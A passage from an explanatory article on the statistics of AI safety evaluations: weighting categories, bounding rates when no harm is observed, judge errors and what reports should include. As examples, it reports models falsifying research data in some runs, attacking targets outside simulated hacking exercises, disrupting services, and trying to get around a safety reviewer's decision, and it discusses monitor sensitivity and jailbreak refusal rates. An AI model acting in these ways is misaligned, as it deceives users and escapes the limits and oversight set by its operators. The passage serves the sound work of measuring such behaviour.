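where $w_g$ is the weight of category $g$ and the weights add up to 1. If the harmful-output rate is 2% in one category and 10% in another, the overall rate is 2.8% when 90% of the prompts come from the first category and 6% when the mix is even. A second model with rates of 3% and 12% is worse in both categories. But if the evaluator tests it on the 90/10 mix and the first model on the even mix, the second model's overall rate is 3.9% and the first's is 6%.

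Using the same weights for both models prevents this reversal, but which model looks better can still depend on the weights, as in OpenAI's jailbreak results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

| Refusal rate | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Average of the other four categories | 86.8% | 78.3% |
| Overall, all five weighted equally | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Overall, with 80% of the weight on cybersecurity | 81.2% | 85.7% |

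Luna comes out ahead whenever cybersecurity has more than about half of the weight. (OpenAI notes that Luna's higher scores may partly reflect a tendency to refuse more requests in general.)

Weights can also change without anyone intending it. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, separated disordered eating from self-harm, and merged two child-safety categories. Suppose ten categories have equal weight, and the harmful-output rate is 4% in one and 1% in the other nine, so the overall rate is 1.3%. If the evaluator splits the worst category into two, each with a rate of 4%, the overall rate rises to 1.55% even though the model hasn't changed. Mythos Preview's overall harmless response rate was 97.84%, 1.4 points below that of Opus 4.6. That comparison is fair if both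 models were tested on the same categories with the same weights, but neither figure can fairly be compared with an overall rate from an older card.

Weighting each category by its share of real traffic is appropriate for estimating how often users receive harmful responses. Equal weights are appropriate when a test treats every category as equally important, but they give small categories a large influence on the overall error. If two category rates have standard errors of 0.5 and 3 points, the overall rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points with equal weights, and about 0.5 points if the first category gets 90% of the weight. Evaluators should fix the weights before seeing the results, and publish the category rates so that readers can apply their own weights.

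### When a test finds no harmful responses

A measured rate of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is $\theta$, the chance of finding no harmful responses among $n$ independent ones is $(1-\theta)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $\theta$ gives a 95% upper bound of approximately

$$\theta_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero harmful responses out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero out of 10,000 with a rate of up to 0.03%.

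In OpenAI's tests of Astra in realistic workplace software, the measured rate was 0.0% for four kinds of misbehaviour, including service disruption. OpenAI then repeated the tests with instructions on when the model must ask the user for confirmation. The instructions reduced misbehaviour overall, but the rate of service disruption rose to 0.3%. If chance explains that increase, the true rate without the instructions is probably not zero either. The table shows only percentages, not the number of runs, so a reader can't compute upper bounds on the true rates.

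The coding simulation does allow the calculation. The monitor gave none of Astra's 54,218 tasks its highest severity grade, so the upper bound is 0.0055%, or about one task in 18,000. This bounds how often the monitor would give that grade. To bound how often the behaviour itself occurs, the evaluator has to divide by the monitor's sensitivity, which is the share of cases it catches. If it caught half, the bound would be about one task in 9,000. Sensitivity is hard to measure for behaviour nobody has yet observed. OpenAI has checked the monitor on synthetic cases, which may be easier to recognise than real ones.

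The bound also applies only to the situation tested, no matter how many times that situation is run. In an experiment that OpenAI describes, Apollo Research ran Astra 20,000 times on a simulated research task whose prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. Astra never falsified the data, which gives an upper bound of 0.015%. Without that explanation, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, more than ten times the bound.

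False alarms can make a low violation rate impossible to demonstrate. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* reserves its top grade for models with fewer than 0.1% violating responses. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 responses with no violations. A judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag three of 3,000 harmless responses on average, and would have a 5% chance of flagging none. A perfectly safe model would therefore usually miss the standard unless people read the flagged responses and removed the false alarms.

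Human labels still limit a safety rate computed by averaging calibrated probabilities. If people label 1,000 random responses and find none harmful, the labels alone support an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of harmful responses, however many more responses the judge scores. Lowering that bound requires evidence that the judge would give harmful responses high scores.

### What a report should include

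The table lists what a reader needs in order to interpret a safety rate.

| Information | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Target quantity: the population, the criterion and the rule for combining answers | Two rates with the same name can measure different things |
| Source and number of prompts, answers per prompt, and model settings | Hard prompts and repeated attempts both raise the rate of harm |
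| Judge, its version and its instructions | A new version can give the same text a different score |
| Threshold, or calibration method and data | A different threshold can change the order of categories |
| Human-labelled sample: its size, how the evaluator chose it, and how labellers settled disagreements | A correction may be wrong for any other population |
| Judge's sensitivity and specificity for each category and model | Differences in judge errors can look like differences in safety |
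| Interval, and the sources of error it covers | An interval for sampling error alone can exclude the true rate |
| Category rates and weights | An overall rate can change when only the mix does |

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the target with a "probabilistic threat model", which specifies what counts as success, how common each kind of harmful goal is, and the conditions of the attack. Small changes to the conditions can change the rate substantially. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Reporting only one of these rates, without the wording of the instructions, would be misleading.

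The definition should also state the unit being counted. For its simulated mental-health conversations, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that follow its policies. If 2% of messages break a policy and each conversation contains 20 messages, 2% to 40% of conversations could contain a violation, depending on how the violations are distributed among conversations.

Clustering also affects the effective sample size. Anthropic tests political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, an average of nine per topic. Results for the same topic are probably correlated, so the test provides less information than 1,350 independent pairs would. If the correlation within topics were 0.3, it would provide about as much information as 400 independent pairs. Readers can make this adjustment because Anthropic reports both the number of pairs and the number of topics.

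The length limit is easy to forget when reporting model settings. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which measured attack success fell as models wrote longer responses, possibly because the judge's error rates depend on length.

A report should give the version of the test as well as the version of the judge. In the original Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety reviewer's decision in 5% of runs. After OpenAI slightly updated the test later that month, Sol's rate was 7.3%. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across system cards because its policies, graders and datasets change.

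Fiedler gives a seven-point checklist for evaluations that use language-model judges. Under this checklist, evaluators should say whether a rate is raw or corrected, name the method, and state whether the human labels come from the model being measured or from another one. They should also say what randomness the interval reflects, such as the choice of test responses, the choice of labelled responses or repeated runs of the judge. The judge's sensitivity, specificity and $J$ also need intervals, because they are estimated from the same limited labels. For comparisons between models, Fiedler adds the difference in $J$ and its interval, and warns against choosing the method that gives the most favourable estimate.

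A report can fit most of this into a paragraph. Here is a hypothetical one:

> We estimate that 2.0% of the chatbot's responses to English-language users in August were harmful under version 3 of our policy (95% interval 1.4% to 2.6%). Two reviewers read 1,000 random responses, with a third settling disagreements, and found 20 harmful. Our judge (version 2, threshold 0.5) flagged 16 of those 20 and 10 of the 980 harmless ones. It also flagged 2.6% of another 20,000 random responses. We combined the two samples with PPI++, and the interval covers sampling error in both. Each topic counts in proportion to its traffic. We give no rates by topic because we found too few harmful responses to estimate them.

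The raw rate of 2.6% would have an interval of only 2.4% to 2.8%, which looks more precise but excludes the better estimate. The paragraph also shows how uncertain the judge's sensitivity is, since catching 16 of 20 harmful responses is consistent with a sensitivity of about 58% to 92%.

Evaluators should keep each prompt, response, score and label, and publish them where it is safe. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their analysis because existing records weren't detailed enough to recompute attack success rates. They also found that studies often define these rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

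### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on the target and on which human labels are available:

1. If the target is the judge's own decisions, such as how often a filter blocks queries, count the decisions.
2. If people have labelled a random sample from each category and model in the report, correct each rate separately with prediction-powered inference, preferably PPI++.
3. If the only labels come from another population, decide which property of the judge's scores is more likely to have stayed the same, use the method that relies on it, and show the result under the other assumption too.
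4. If there are no labels, report the share of responses that the judge flagged and call it the judge-positive rate.

In the third case, the two results show how much the conclusion depends on the assumption. Suppose 25% of the responses in the old labelled sample were harmful, and the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 now flags 40% of a new model's responses. If the calibration curve has stayed the same, averaging gives a rate of 23%. If the score distributions have stayed the same, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 17%. The evaluator might have good reason to prefer one figure, but readers should see both. The true rate could also lie outside that range.

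In the fourth case, calling the result a "harmful-output rate" would be misleading because the evaluator hasn't measured how many outputs are harmful. The evaluator can accurately report that "the judge flagged 4% of responses at a threshold of 0.5", even if the judge is often wrong.

Even a few labels allow a stronger statement. Suppose people read 50 random responses from the flagged 4% and find 11 harmful. Then about 0.9% of all responses are both harmful and flagged, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.4%. The total harmful-output rate may be higher, because this estimate leaves out any harmful responses that the judge passed.

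Some tests don't need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, often aims only to show that a failure is possible. One example that a person has checked is enough to show this.
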